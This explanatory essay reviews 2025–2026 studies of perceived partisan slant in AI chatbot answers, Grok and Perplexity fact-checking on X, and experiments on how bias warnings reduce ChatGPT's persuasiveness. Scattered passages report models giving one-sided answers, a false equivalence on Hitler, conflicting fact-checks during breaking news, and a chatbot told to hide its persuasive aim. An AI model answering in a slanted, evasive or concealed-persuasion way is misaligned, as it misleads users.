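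The researchers averaged the judgments into a slant score for each model, with negative numbers showing a lean towards Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02. If a judgment counts as −1 for a Democratic slant, +1 for a Republican slant and 0 for neither, a score of −0.17 means that judgments of a Democratic slant outnumbered judgments of a Republican one by 17 in every 100. For example, 30 Democratic, 13 Republican and 57 neither would give that score.

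On that reading, o3's slant was modest but very consistent. Readers saw it as leaning left on 27 of the 30 topics and as unslanted on the other three. They saw Gemini as leaning left on six topics, right on three, and neither way on the other 21. Gemini's score was near zero mainly because most of its answers looked neutral, and only slightly because its left- and right-leaning answers cancelled out.

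*AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) reports how readers rated three answers to the question "Should the United States abolish the death penalty or retain it?" They rated an answer from Qwen, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, as well to the left, one from Gemini as neutral, and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning.

Harrison quotes an answer from an Alibaba model that favoured abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance, and added that ending it "shows that human life is always valuable". The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers could tell which side it took from its conclusion and omissions, without finding a factual error or knowing that a Chinese company made the model.

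### What each party saw

On 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Averaged by company, OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times as strong as that of Google's models, which had the weakest. xAI's models had the second strongest, despite Musk's complaints about left-wing bias in AI. The averages for Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

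Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats did for seven of the eight. Some of these slants must have been very small, given the results for Google and DeepSeek.

The Democrats' ratings are the most informative part of the study, because Democrats had no partisan reason to find fault with answers that leaned their way. If only Republicans had seen a slant, motivated reasoning would have been an obvious explanation. The Democrats' agreement with them suggests that the texts did favour one side, at least by the standards of American politics in 2025.

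The difference in degree is harder to interpret. Republicans may have exaggerated the slant because they disliked the conclusions, Democrats may have overlooked some of it because they agreed with those conclusions, or both. Without an agreed standard for a neutral answer, nobody can tell which party's ratings were more accurate.

### Telling the models to be neutral

The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance and had participants judge the new answers, which contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". A Google model's answer on the death penalty presented strong arguments for both positions and included the point that states "remain divided on its use". Participants saw less slant in the neutral answers, considered them better, and were more likely to trust them and to consider using the model that wrote them.

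According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, the instruction reduced perceived slant, particularly among Republicans. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also describe a modest increase in Republicans' interest in using the models.

Nobody saw a brand, so a company's reputation can't explain that increase. It suggests that part of conservative distrust is a reaction to the text itself and that a developer could reduce it with one line of instructions. But participants only reported what they might do. The researchers also think the instruction worked by making the models use more ambivalent words. If so, a developer might make an assistant look more neutral by teaching it to hedge, without improving its arguments for either side.

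The models were also poor at predicting which answers people would find biased, which matters because companies use their own models to grade themselves.

### Why Grok came out furthest left in the second run

The team collected new ratings in late summer 2025 of the major models released by then. Readers now rated every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning and placed Grok furthest to the left. Republicans again saw the most left-wing slant, but Democrats also saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models for which Hall compares the parties.

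Hall doesn't explain why Grok replaced OpenAI's models at the left end. xAI moved up only one place, from second in the first run. One of several possible reasons is that the models themselves changed, since companies update them every few months.

Averaging could also have affected the order. The first ranking combined all of a company's models, and Grimmer pointed out that OpenAI's differed from one another. One strongly slanted OpenAI model could have pulled the company's average to the left, then been left out of a later comparison limited to major models. The answers used for comparison matter too, because an answer may look more partisan beside a neutral one than beside another partisan one. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need the same people to rate both sets of answers together.

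A ranking of companies by slant can therefore go out of date within months. But in both runs, most models leaned left, Gemini was close to neutral, and Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did.

### Whether people really prefer unslanted answers

In the second run, Republicans, Democrats and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that readers had scored as unslanted. Partisans rated answers slanted towards their own party more highly than other people did, but still well below the unslanted ones. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole don't want an AI that echoes their political views.

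These ratings may overstate how much readers prefer neutral answers. Calling an answer slanted is already a criticism, so it isn't surprising that readers give lower marks for quality to answers they consider slanted. Readers may also fail to notice a slant they share. A Republican who finds a conservative answer sensible might rate it as both unslanted and good, and agreement would then look like a preference for neutrality.

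Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by classifying answers according to the instructions the model was given. Their 2026 experiment is also the closest to a repeat of the Westwood, Grimmer and Hall study on newer models, though a different team ran it and used a different measure. They took 200 questions on 20 issues from Reddit posts. Some questions were neutral and others were heavily loaded. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote a separate answer arguing for each side, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side.

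The researchers recruited 7,434 Americans through the online platform Prolific. Each participant read four unlabelled answers on different issues and rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). They grouped people by their position on each issue instead of by party because many held a mix of liberal and conservative views. The table gives the average approval from each side.

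| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

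People on both sides liked an answer that argued their own case slightly more than a balanced one. The difference was 0.06 on each side, compared with a drop of more than 0.25 when the answer argued the opposing case. Participants rated the balanced answer almost exactly as fair as one that took their side.

Liberals approved of GPT-5.4's usual answers almost as much as they did of answers written to argue the liberal case (0.72 against 0.75), while conservatives approved of them much less than they did of answers written to argue the conservative case (0.60 against 0.74). Of the five models, GPT-5.4 had the widest gap between the sides and Grok the narrowest. Their positions were reversed in the summer of 2025, but different models, questions or measures could each explain the change, and other tests of Grok also disagree.

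Grok's even score is also less impressive than it looks, because its leans on different issues partly cancelled out. Its answers did better with liberals on abortion and affirmative action, and with conservatives on deportation and transgender athletes. On 19 of the 20 issues, at least one other answer pleased one side more without pleasing the other side less.

Balanced answers lowered approval much more on some issues than on others. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they read a balanced answer instead of one that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. The researchers attribute these drops to people who objected to any mention of the other side. One participant who read a balanced answer about school vouchers complained, "There are not two sides of this coin." Some users will see an assistant that is neutral on every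 subject as evasive or worse on the subjects they care about most.

### What the ratings imply about trust in each brand

Conservatives' approval of the five models' usual answers ranged only from 0.59 to 0.64, which gives them little reason to choose one assistant over another for its text. They liked Claude's answers slightly more than Grok's, even though Anthropic has been in open dispute with the Trump administration and Musk has promised to make Grok politically neutral. Liberals gave Grok 0.61 and every other model at least 0.69, so Grok's answers may be part of the reason if Democrats avoid it. If many Republicans choose Grok, its reputation, price or place on X would explain that better than its answers.

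In 2025 the answers themselves gave people even less basis for choosing a brand by its politics, because nearly all the models leaned the same way. Hall compares this with the history of American newspapers. In 1870 almost 90% of urban dailies that covered politics advertised their party ties, and readers could pick one that matched their own. He thinks AI companies could also end up competing on ideology. He told Harrison that a choice of models with different politics might make people feel less coerced, but asked whether it is good for an assistant to tell people only what they already believe.

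Balance lowered ratings only slightly in the Stray experiment, which suggests that demand for partisan assistants may be weaker than one would expect from the public argument over "woke AI". People might still behave differently when they can choose an assistant that agrees with them every day. A difference of 0.06 on a single answer may not matter, or it may add up over hundreds of conversations. Neither study followed people long enough to find out.

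Perceived slant also can't be the main influence on trust in AI generally. Republicans see more left-wing slant in the answers, yet in the national polls they trust AI brands more than Democrats do, and trust AI for political information slightly more. Most people don't use assistants mainly for politics, and attitudes towards the companies and their allies in Washington may affect trust more. If more neutral answers raised only Republicans' trust, the partisan gap in trust would widen.

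This evidence does not establish how much a brand name adds to the slant people see, because neither team also showed readers the same answers with the names attached.

### Slant, accuracy and the choice of question

Hall accepts that readers can see a wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as slanted. In February 2024, when someone asked Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's tweeting of memes had harmed society more, it replied that both were bad and left the decision to the individual, a problem Google soon fixed. A reader's sense of balance is a poor guide on a question like that, and Hall told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea". He and his colleagues planned further tests on questions with clear factual answers, where he thought stating facts might come across as bias.

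Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that readers in their study were mistaking facts for slant, because the questions mostly concern values and Republicans, Democrats and independents all saw slant across many topics. This argument is convincing for the death penalty, where people can agree on the facts and still disagree about what to do, but less so for tariffs, where economic evidence bears directly on the answer.

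Tariffs also show that hiding the brand doesn't remove every political cue. A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *does chatgpt really have a strong left wing bias*, points out that before Trump most Republicans readily cited evidence that tariffs do harm. The same answer making that case could have seemed conservative then and can seem liberal now. Political leaders influence which conclusions people associate with each party, and readers apply those associations to unlabelled text.

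The results also depend on how researchers ask the questions. The same post reruns a Washington Post test that counted how often models gave only the left-leaning argument. The newspaper had told the models to write at most 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. The rerun removed these constraints in stages, then excluded questions where few people in one party held the position assigned to that party, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. The table shows the share of answers that gave only the left-leaning argument.

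| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the extra instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without the fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

AI models, not the public, scored the answers in the rerun. The lean also didn't disappear. On a stricter measure that counted any preference for the left-leaning side, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's still showed one. Stray and colleagues found that approval fell when users worded their questions in a politically charged way, so realistic questions can also lower approval.

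Both 2025 runs used models that their makers have since replaced, so their scores are weak evidence about the assistants on sale now. Even with current models, a blind rating would apply only to the kind of answer that readers saw. For example, the same reader might find a 30-word answer from Claude one-sided but a 300-word answer even-handed.

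## Who asks Grok and who asks Perplexity on X

On X, people can be seen choosing which AI assistant to ask, which tests that hide the brand can't show. A user who doubts a post can reply to it and tag an AI account, often with the words "@grok is this true?", and the bot replies publicly. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied the people who did this with two bots: Grok, which is built into X, and Perplexity, which is run by an AI search company of the same name. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, and Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. This is the clearest evidence of sorting by brand in people's behavior rather than their answers to pollsters, though features of X may explain some of it.

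### How the researchers found requests and inferred party

The researchers collected English-language posts that tagged Grok or Perplexity between February and September 2025 and identified the fact-check requests. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. According to the news site Indicator, the most common message to Grok was "@grok is this true?", with 447,083 posts.

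The February 2026 version of the paper counted 1,671,841 requests. According to Wack and Warren's *Fact-check?* (2026), which studied later requests to Grok, a September revision retitled *Fact-checking using AI* counts 1,555,275, or 7% fewer. The total depends heavily on what is considered a fact-check. *Grok in the Wild* (2026) sorted three months of Grok's interactions by purpose and classed 21.7% as fact-checks and another 51% as requests for other kinds of information.

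X doesn't record which party its users support, so researchers have to infer it. In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) gave each user two scores based on the accounts that user followed. The first depended on which prominent political figures the user followed, and the second placed the user on a scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. If the scores disagreed or one was missing, the researchers had a language model classify the user from their 500 most recent posts. They kept only users for whom at least two of the three methods agreed.

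Any method of this kind misclassifies some people. Journalists follow politicians they would never vote for, people who follow no political figures are hard to classify, and independents can be labeled as Democrats or Republicans. English-language posts also come from India, Britain and many other countries, where following Trump doesn't make someone a Republican.

Random mistakes in classifying users by party would make any partisan sorting look weaker than it is. If a method put 15% of each party's supporters in the other party, a group that was really 66% Republican would appear to be 61% Republican. Mistakes related to the brand are more worrying. If following Musk counted as a sign of Republican sympathies, the method would misclassify Democrats who follow him for news of his companies. Those people may be especially likely to use Grok, which would make its users look more Republican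 than they are.

### How far the two groups differ

Rand wrote in a Bluesky summary of the February version that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. If those figures compare the number of requesters from each party, Republicans made up about 61% of Grok's requesters and Democrats about 54% of Perplexity's. The September version reports the same lean for each bot.

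On these figures, party and choice of bot are related, but not closely. The people asking Grok were 61% Republican and 39% Democratic, while those asking Perplexity were 54% Democratic and 46% Republican. Guessing a requester's party from the bot alone would not be much better than tossing a coin.

### Whether X itself explains the pattern

X's users seem to be more evenly divided between the parties than Hall suggests in *AI's Political Architecture*, which describes the platform as leaning right. The balance matters because if most active users were Republicans, most people asking any bot there would be too. Tech Policy Press cites a survey, the Neely Social Media Index, in which Democrats clearly outnumbered Republicans among American users in spring 2023, but the two groups were about even by the 2024 election. In a sample of posts that ended in November 2024, Renault, Mosleh and Rand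 found that Democrats still posted more than Republicans, although the Republican share had risen considerably since Musk bought the site. Both sources stop before the fact-checking data begin, so the balance may have shifted again.

Even a large Republican majority on X wouldn't explain why Grok's requesters lean Republican while Perplexity's lean Democratic. Rand's figures imply 1.59 Republicans for every Democrat among Grok's requesters and 0.86 among Perplexity's. The first ratio is 1.84 times the second, whatever the mix of people on the site. The mix does affect whether both groups of requesters are unusual or only one. If the people willing to ask a bot are evenly split between the parties, Grok disproportionately attracts Republicans and Perplexity disproportionately attracts Democrats. If 61% of them are Republicans, Grok attracts a cross-section and only Perplexity's requesters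 are unusual.

Grok's placement on the site makes the second possibility plausible. X opened Grok to non-paying users in December 2024, according to DW, and it became the obvious bot to ask. People who tag Perplexity have to know its account exists. They may be more interested in technology or better educated than the average user, and Democrats are more likely than Republicans to have a degree. The people who tag Perplexity could therefore lean Democratic even if none of them cared about Musk's politics. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare people with the same education on a site that gave both bots equal prominence.

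Some requests are jokes or attempts to mock the author of a post. Wack and Warren took a 10% sample of requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and had a language model judge whether each was sincere. It classified 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question, whereas Renault and colleagues had excluded only about 5% of answers as humorous. Insincere requests are still unlikely to explain the Republican lean in requests to Grok. If a quarter of requests were insincere and the rest came equally from both parties, Republicans would have to make more than 90% of the insincere ones to reach 61% overall.

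A sincere request isn't always a sign of trust either. Correcting a stranger in public can provoke abuse, and *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) examines Grok as a way to make the correction without becoming the target. A Democrat arguing with a Republican might choose Grok because the Republican would find Musk's bot harder to dismiss. Such requests would make trust look less divided by party than it is.

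Other people want a second opinion. The Quint describes an argument about schooling in India in which Grok's reply supported the original post ("no agenda, just numbers talking"), and another user then asked Perplexity. Request counts don't show whether someone trusts Perplexity or simply disliked Grok's answer.

### Whose posts people question

Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, which Rand estimates were about twice as likely to attract a request. Both bots also rated Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats' posts. Republicans who ask Grok hoping that Musk's company will side with them will therefore often be disappointed.

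People question claims that look doubtful or important, so these posts aren't a random sample of what each party writes. Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress in 2025, which may have drawn more attention to their claims. But a similar pattern appeared in Community Notes while Joe Biden was president. Community Notes lets X users add corrections to misleading posts, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. In a 2025 paper, Renault and colleagues examined notes written between January 2023 and June 2024 and found that Republicans had written 69.8% of the posts whose notes passed this test, 2.3 times as many as Democrats. The ratio was 1.7 or 2.1 when the researchers inferred party using only one of the two follower-based methods.

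Of the notes proposed on Republicans' posts, 10.4% passed, compared with 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts. If Democrats were flagging their opponents' posts out of spite, the notes on Republicans' posts should have passed less often, because Republicans would reject them. The bots' harsher ratings of Republicans are therefore weak evidence of bias. A bot that found fault with both parties equally often would look more neutral but might be less accurate.

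### How often the bots agree with each other and with fact-checkers

In the February version of the study, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts that both had checked. They contradicted each other on 13.6%, with one rating a claim true and the other false. They differed less sharply on the remaining 33.8%, for example when one gave a clear verdict and the other a mixed one.

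The flat contradictions are the most serious for a divided public. If Republicans consulted only Grok and Democrats only Perplexity, they would get opposite verdicts on about one in seven of these posts. The rate for ordinary posts is probably lower, since people have more reason to consult both bots when a claim is disputed.

Wack and Warren found much closer agreement in 2026. They gave one of Perplexity's models a sample of posts that Grok had already checked. Among the posts it could resolve, the model agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Most of the apparent improvement comes from leaving out unclear cases. If they are also left out of the 2025 data, agreement there could be as high as 79% (52.6 out of 66.2). The systems diverge most on mixed verdicts. Of 167 claims that Grok rated mixed and Perplexity's model could resolve, the model judged 100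 accurate.

Two bots can agree and both be wrong, so Renault and colleagues also hired professional fact-checkers. The comparison changed between versions of the paper.

| Version | Posts | Grok and fact-checkers | Perplexity and fact-checkers | Fact-checkers with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 100 | 54.5% | 57.7% | 64.0% |
| September 2026 | 188 | 57.9% (Grok-3) | – | 59.3% |

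In February, both bots agreed with the professional fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. On the larger sample, the gap for Grok-3 is only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. More than half of the narrowing comes from the fact-checkers agreeing less often on the larger set of posts, and the rest from Grok's higher score. The fact-checkers' disagreement also limits any bot's score, since a bot that copied one of them perfectly would match the others only about 59% of the time.

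Rand reports that Grok-4, which the team accessed directly through xAI's programming interface, agreed with fact-checkers 64% of the time. That was more often than the bot on X did, and as often as the fact-checkers in the February sample agreed with one another. Part of the bot's shortfall may therefore have come from how X ran it.

Averages over many posts can also hide failures on breaking news, when people most want a quick answer. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war and found inaccurate and conflicting verifications. Indicator, which publicly tracks the posts that draw the most requests, thinks Grok's assessments are probably right more often than wrong overall, but strongly advises against relying on a single one about fast-moving news.

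### How people respond when they see Grok's name

Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the bots' fact-checks moved participants' beliefs towards the verdict about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but this difference did not appear when the bot was unnamed or identified as Perplexity.

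This comparison, which the blind ratings of political answers lacked, suggests that people are divided more by Grok's name than by its answers. Readers in the blind ratings had placed Grok's answers furthest to the left, so the text gave Republicans no obvious reason to prefer Grok. Rand adds that trust in Grok is highly polarised.

Some Democrats more likely used Perplexity as an available alternative to Musk's bot, which they were avoiding, than because it seemed to be on their side. If it had seemed that way to them, Perplexity's name should have divided participants by party, as Grok's did. But a sample of this size could have missed a small partisan difference over Perplexity, and possible differences in education could still be part of the explanation.

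Readers may rely so heavily on Grok's name because its answers often give them little else to judge by. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers in the early 2026 sample named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no evidence. Readers may be using the name to guess where the information came from. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports experiments on a related question, using chatbots set up to lean left or right.

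Before Grok existed, AI fact-checking seems to have appealed more to the left. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two large experiments in the United States and Britain, run during the 2020 and 2022 news cycles. AI fact-checkers generally reduced belief in false news more than human fact-checkers did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and often gave more weight to the reputation of the news source. Musk's brand may have changed how Republicans see AI fact-checkers. The experiments can't establish this, because the older ones compared AI with people and the newer one compared named with unnamed bots.

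The effect on X is probably smaller than in a survey, where everyone sees the fact-check. According to *Grok in the Wild*, Grok replied to only about 62% of the posts that called on it, and half of its replies had 20 or fewer views after 48 hours. The person who asked and others already in the argument are the most likely to read an answer.

### What happens to Community Notes

Grok may also be drawing people away from Community Notes. Indicator reports on work by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok's introduction to project Community Notes activity without it. Over the next three months, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial drop in proposed notes. They suspect that people are using the bots instead, but they don't claim to have shown that Grok caused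 the decline, and participation was already weakening.

Most requests to Grok concern posts that Community Notes never covers. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, 84.4% had no note and 3.3% displayed one. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds, whereas the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Community Notes displays a note only after people who usually disagree with one another have approved it, while Grok's verdicts appear without anyone's approval. Republicans and Democrats also respond differently to the Grok name.

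## What happens when people are told that ChatGPT is biased against their party

Grok's name may divide Americans because of what they have already heard about Musk, which researchers can't assign at random. They can randomly assign a new warning about an assistant. DiGiuseppe and Robison, political scientists at Leiden University, told some Americans that ChatGPT leaned towards the other party just before it tried to correct their beliefs about economics. ChatGPT still changed many people's minds, but it shifted their beliefs about 28% less than those of people who had read no warning.

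### How the experiment worked

Between December 17, 2025 and January 4, 2026, the researchers recruited Americans through Prolific and asked them about six economic topics. On each topic, participants chose between a popular belief and a statement reflecting the consensus of academic economists, then rated from 0 to 4 how much they agreed with their choice. The popular beliefs, which the researchers call misconceptions, were that the federal government should cut spending when money is short, as a household must; that rent control leads to more and better affordable housing; that each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen; that trade deficits cost the country factories and jobs; that tax cuts pay for themselves; and that buying American-made goods makes the country wealthier.

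The researchers picked these topics so that the misconceptions would not all suit one party. In the initial pool, 93% of people agreed at least moderately with one or more of the misconceptions. The 2,144 people in the final sample each discussed one of their own misconceptions with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The researchers gave the model the participant's answer and told it to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

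Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. The partisan warnings depended on which party a participant felt closer to, so even independents had to choose one. The last column of the table shows how much smaller the drop in agreement with the misconception was in each group than in the group with no warning.

| Group | What participants read first | Persuasion lost, in points on the 0–4 scale |
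|---|---|---|
| No warning | A blank waiting screen | – |
| General caution | AI may have some bias, which companies try to reduce | 0.03 |
| Mild partisan warning | ChatGPT's training data leans towards the other party | 0.27 |
| Strong partisan warning | The same, plus facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph | 0.34 |

In the strong version, Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and they saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former Speaker of the House. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and had recently criticised their party on economic matters, and they saw a photograph of him with Trump at the White House. The facts and photographs were all real, so a politician of either party could use Altman's public record to portray ChatGPT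 as hostile without lying.

### How much persuasion the warnings removed

Average agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 points after the mild warning, and 0.86 points after the strong warning. Compared with no warning, the mild warning reduced persuasion by 23% (95% confidence interval 9% to 35%) and the strong warning reduced it by 28% (16% to 40%).

Some participants changed sides completely, going from at least moderately agreeing with the misconception to not agreeing with it, or to agreeing with the economists' statement. The strong warning reduced their share from 34.4% to 22.1%, or by about 12 of every 100 people who had the conversation.

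The material about Altman seems to have added little. The strong and mild warnings differ by only 0.07 points, which could easily be chance, so a single paragraph about training data may have produced most of the effect. The general caution had no detectable effect, but it was closer to a reassurance than an accusation. It told participants to treat ChatGPT's answers as "helpful tools" and said that companies use various techniques to reduce bias.

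The 28% may understate the loss. The researchers selected people because they agreed with a misconception, and some of them would probably have given a lower answer the second time even without the conversation, perhaps because they had answered carelessly at first. No group answered the same question twice without discussing it in between, so the size of this drift is unknown. If it accounted for 0.3 of the 1.20 points, the conversation would have caused a fall of 0.9, and the strong warning would have removed 38% of that. The 0.34-point difference between the groups would still hold, because the researchers assigned the warnings at random.

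The strong warning also reduced participants' trust in chatbots to provide reliable information by 0.10 standard deviations, less than half its effect on their economic beliefs (0.22). Unlike the banner that Ibrahim and colleagues tested, this warning reduced the chatbot's influence more than it reduced people's stated trust.

People's support for politicians using AI to learn about policy fell by 0.24 standard deviations, and their willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge their own opinions fell by 0.20. They may think they can correct for an assistant's bias themselves but doubt that a member of Congress would.

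### Whether Republicans and Democrats reacted differently

In the group with no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, as the blind ratings would suggest. Both partisan warnings made this belief more common in both parties, and the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. The strong warning's effect on persuasion was somewhat larger among Democrats, but a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.40).

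That isn't strong evidence that the parties react equally. DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited enough people to detect an effect in the whole sample, but comparing effects between two halves of it is much less precise. If the parties were about the same size, the margin of error on the difference between them would be roughly 0.22 standard deviations, as large as the effect of the warning itself. The two versions of the strong warning also weren't equivalent, because a comparison with Hitler is more inflammatory than a donation to an inaugural fund.

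Still, party alone doesn't seem to make people resist a chatbot. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), chatbots argued against conspiracy theories about the first attempt to assassinate Trump and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Participants weren't told that the chatbots were biased. Republicans believed the theories more strongly at the start, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the chatbots were more persuasive with one party than with the other.

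If Republicans and Democrats react to accusations of bias in much the same way, whether trust divides by party depends on who hears which accusation. Campaigns against ChatGPT from both parties would reduce its influence on everyone without opening a gap between Republicans and Democrats. A gap would open if only one party's leaders attacked ChatGPT, or if each party's leaders attacked a different assistant.

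### Why warned participants argued more

DiGiuseppe and Robison wanted to know whether warned participants simply discounted what ChatGPT told them or argued back, as motivated reasoners would. They had another model, GPT-5 mini, compare the transcripts in pairs and pick the one in which the human was more argumentative. Each transcript appeared in about 30 comparisons.

The researchers converted the judge's choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which can also rank chess players from their wins and losses. If two transcripts have scores a and b, the chance that the judge picks the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-unit lead for the first gives 73%. The researchers then repeated the procedure for dismissiveness.

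Participants who saw the strong warning wrote more and argued more than those who saw no warning. They clearly didn't disengage, and there was little sign that they became more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison conclude that this pattern best fits motivated reasoning, in which the accusation gives people a partisan reason to defend what they already believed.

Some other results fit that account less well. The warnings also worked on people whose misconception went against their own party's usual position, such as Republicans who favoured rent control. Those people had no party policy to defend, although they may still have disliked conceding a point to an opponent. The effect was also not significantly larger among strong partisans or people most hostile to the other party, who should have the strongest partisan motive.

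People can argue more with a chatbot even when no party is involved. In the British experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, some participants saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. They reported more counterarguing and wrote slightly more messages than the control group (3.4 against 3.0), and their views shifted about half as much, by 6.3 points out of 100. People may simply argue back once they notice that someone is trying to persuade them. In the American experiment, the judge was instructed to count a demand for justification as argumentative, but a careful reader with no partisan motive might also make one.

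Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, also reduced persuasion without mentioning a party. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, they warned some participants that language models can have motives beyond accuracy and that people can prompt them to manipulate. The warning cut the change in political attitudes by 48% (37% to 60%). Telling participants which side the model would argue for made no significant further difference. Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly.

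This warning removed a larger percentage of the attitude change than the strong partisan warning did, but only because attitudes in these experiments moved much less. It removed about 2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the equivalent of 8.5 for the partisan warning. The topics and measures differed, so the two can't really be ranked. But the comparison suggests why the general caution failed in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. That caution described bias as a technical flaw that companies were working on, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning attributed a motive to the model.

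Nobody in the experiment read that ChatGPT was biased towards their own party, a comparison that would have helped to show how much of the effect is partisan. If that warning had reduced persuasion as much as the warning of bias against their party, the likely cause would be suspicion of any bias. If it had made no difference, or had made ChatGPT more persuasive, the cause would be partisanship. The park-ranger experiment by Clark and colleagues suggests that both could contribute, because an endorsement reduced support for the rangers even among the favoured candidate's supporters.

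### What the ChatGPT label does without an accusation

In *Artificial Influence?* (2025), Goel and colleagues tested whether people find an argument more convincing because they think it comes from ChatGPT. They recruited 1,690 Americans who held at least one false or unsupported belief. The participants who had a conversation all talked to GPT-4o, for up to five rounds. Some knew it was ChatGPT, while others thought they were talking to an expert on the topic or to a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them.

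Participants became less certain of the belief under all three labels, and 29% switched to the accurate alternative. The expert label did better than the fellow-respondent label, but the ChatGPT label did not.

Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, reports that in the same study, certainty fell for all Democratic-aligned beliefs and for all Republican-aligned ones except those about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

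These results are compatible with those of DiGiuseppe and Robison because the two experiments compared different things. Goel and colleagues compared ChatGPT with people, and nobody had given participants a reason to distrust any of them. DiGiuseppe and Robison compared how convincing ChatGPT was before and after it was accused of bias. A source with no special credibility can still lose credibility, just as a stranger becomes less convincing once someone says that he works for the other side.

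Researchers disagree about why chatbots persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison suggest that it may be partly because they seem neutral. Goel and colleagues found that participants who considered AI more objective or more knowledgeable weren't significantly more persuaded by the conversation labelled as ChatGPT. DiGiuseppe and Robison point out that this study measured beliefs about neutrality rather than changing them, so other differences between people could have hidden an effect. Goel also anticipated something like DiGiuseppe and Robison's result in 2025, writing that AI's messages could become less persuasive if trust fell among particular groups.

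In other experiments, too, a label alone did little. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people changed their minds by about the same amount whether they thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert, so even the expert's advantage isn't a consistent finding. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced the same model to 403 Americans as either American or Chinese. Participants rated the "Chinese" model's intentions as less good beforehand, but moved towards its position just as far. Liu and colleagues suggest that a foreign rival may feel more remote than the other party at home. Their sample was also too small to rule out a difference of up to 0.28 standard deviations, which is larger than the strong partisan warning's effect of 0.22.

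### From one conversation to everyday use

The experiment tested only GPT-4.1, which was already an older type of model that answers without a separate reasoning stage. Warnings in general seem to affect how people respond to newer models too. Orchinik and Rand used Grok 4.5 in one of their experiments, and the experiment with British participants used GPT-5.6, though neither of those warnings was partisan.

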